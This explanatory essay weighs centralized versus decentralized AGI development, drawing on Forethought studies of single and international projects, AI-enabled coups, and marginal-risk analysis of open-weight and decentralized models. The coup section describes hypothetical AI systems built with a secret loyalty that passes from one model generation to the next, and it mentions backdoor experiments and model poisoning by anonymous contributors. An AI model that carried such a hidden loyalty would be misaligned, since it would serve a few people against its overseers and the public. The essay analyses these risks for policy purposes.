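Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the United States and its allies should combine their efforts into a single project. Western companies would race one another less, but China might speed up in response. A single project's weights might be easier to protect, but they would be more worth stealing. Centralizing would more clearly concentrate power, because no rival would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a competitor. Its founders could write checks and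 balances into its rules, but a project with enormous power might ignore them. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

A later study, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explains how the people in charge of such a project might escape all control. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI could remove that obstacle in several ways:

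- A government could replace its staff with AI systems that obey one leader.
- A company's chief executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until it reached systems used by the military.
- A few people could keep the best models for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

The study recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that developers share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups, and that governments avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. According to the study, the danger is serious even with several competing developers, but significantly greater with one.

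These scenarios are hypothetical and require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Backdoor experiments make a secret loyalty more plausible, but they produced simple behaviors in fairly small models. They did not produce a plan that survived from one generation of models to the next.

Spreading the technology more widely has its own dangers. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that other developers, and eventually open models, will match Mythos's hacking abilities. A small group could then disrupt important digital systems at a critical political moment without being stronger than everyone else. Another post there, *AI centralization and the one ring*, deliberately presents only the concerns about a single project, but acknowledges that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

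How much a single project would matter depends partly on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if progress became extremely rapid, the first project to build AGI might decide what happens to the rest of the world and share power only if it chose to. Slower progress would give rivals and governments more time to respond.

### Could several countries share one project?

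An international project could keep the benefits of one developer while limiting any single country's power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine founding countries would fund the project and ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them. Half of its computing power would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches for its data centers, and each country would hold an encrypted part of the model weights.

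Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders a combined 15%, and countries that respect the agreement 10%, leaving 23% for new investors. The United States could therefore win ordinary votes on its own. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and, in one version of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

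That extra condition matters because companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

of the votes, enough for a major decision without any other country. The agreement of six founders would then be the only formal obstacle. The off-switches might offer better protection, although the proposal admits that the United States might not accept them.

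The proposal's author tentatively prefers this plan for a single project to the alternatives, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since first writing it.

### Would shared ownership be safer?

Long argues that decentralized training would reduce the total risk from advanced AI, even though it creates the no-off problem. In one of Long's examples, if most students learned from AI tutors built by a few companies, those companies would influence how a generation understands politics and economics, and nobody outside them could examine the training data. In a shared training run, the data and methods would be public. Smaller countries could contribute computers and gain a say in the design, instead of depending on models that other countries build and regulate. Long also expects cooperation to weaken the pressure to race.

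The suspension of Anthropic's models in June supports the point about smaller countries, because it followed a US order about foreign access. Openness is a weaker argument for decentralization, since a single organization can also publish its data and methods. The argument about racing is weaker still, because decentralized projects compete too. Bittensor's co-founder promised a trillion-parameter model soon after Covenant AI left the network.

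Shared ownership might not spread power very far either. In Long's design, contributors own a share of the model in proportion to the computation they supply, and Long acknowledges that large data centers could join. Under this rule, someone who spent about $1.3 million renting slightly more than half of the machines for a run like Covenant-72B would own most of the model.

Better methods for training over slow connections may even strengthen the largest companies, since Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to adopt any useful innovation quickly. Decentralized runs also don't reduce the chip industry's power. Covenant-72B's contributors needed Nvidia's B200 chips to join.

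A 2026 essay on a personal blog, *Permissionless Scaling*, takes the opposite view to Long's. It argues that open runs mainly benefit people who want capable AI without paying for safety work, obeying regulations or risking their reputations. Open-source programmers put their names to their code and mechanics are liable for bad repairs, but anonymous contributors face no such consequences if they poison a model. The essay adds that people with little money would gain more from subsidized access to the leading companies' models.

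The point about consequences is good, although contributors can lose rewards, and a deposit if the project requires one. But the essay, drafted with the help of AI, offers no evidence about why people join these runs. Anyone who only wanted a capable model without safeguards could download a better one than Covenant-72B and fine-tune it. Subsidized access also leaves the company and its government in control of who can use the model and what it will do.

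### What do decentralized runs add to the risk?

Most arguments about decentralized training compare it with a world in which companies keep their weights private. In reality, several companies already publish theirs. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose asking about marginal risk, meaning the harm that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Their test has six steps, which can be applied to hacking with Covenant-72B:

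1. **Name the threat.** A criminal with a rented server uses the model to build attacks from known software flaws.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Criminals already have automated tools, and they can download stronger open-weight models such as GLM-5.2.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Software companies fix flaws and pay people who report them.
4. **Estimate what the model adds.** Covenant-72B is about as capable as a 2023 model, so it probably adds almost nothing for someone who can run GLM-5.2.
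5. **Consider new defenses.** Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Covenant AI reported no hacking tests, so the estimate in step 4 rests on the model's general ability.

The answer depends heavily on the type of harm. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerably to the risk from fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone or laptop. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had left part of the analysis incomplete. Their judgment about software flaws is now out of date, since AISI has found an open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos 5.

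Today's decentralized models would pass this test easily. Clark estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands. But the comparison would change if companies stopped publishing weights, because a decentralized model could then be the most capable one that anyone can download. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training could spread advanced capabilities most in that situation. A group could start from an older open-weight model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2.

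Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for unforeseen dangers. Testing models one at a time also misses what organizers learn from each run. Covenant-72B, for example, may add almost no risk itself but still make a much larger run easier. If a model's weights existed only inside a network, the test would also have to consider more than the model's abilities, because the network could be harder to shut down than an ordinary service, which would add risk.

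### What should change each side's mind?

People on both sides can point to real dangers, so it is useful to ask which future events would count against each view.

| Claim | Supporters of concentration should reconsider if | Opponents should reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are easier to enforce | Someone secretly trains a model near the frontier, or governments repeatedly back down because they need a company's products | Regulators make several large companies accept changes they opposed, while decentralized projects ignore similar orders |
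| The rules are better | New rules burden small competitors but leave the largest companies' own risks alone | Regulators use what they learn inside companies to write strict rules, and lobbying fails to weaken them |
| Serious harm is less likely | One developer pulls far ahead and refuses outside checks, or a hidden loyalty survives independent audits | Attackers cause a disaster with a freely available model that restrictions on access would have prevented |

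The June order, the Pentagon dispute and the limits of company self-reporting are evidence mainly about the first two rows. There is much less evidence about the third, because neither a coup with AI nor a disaster from a decentralized model has happened. Waiting for either would be a poor way to decide, so governments will have to choose with only indirect evidence about the outcome that matters most. That favors measures that would help whether training is centralized or decentralized, such as buying from several suppliers and testing open-weight models as their abilities grow.
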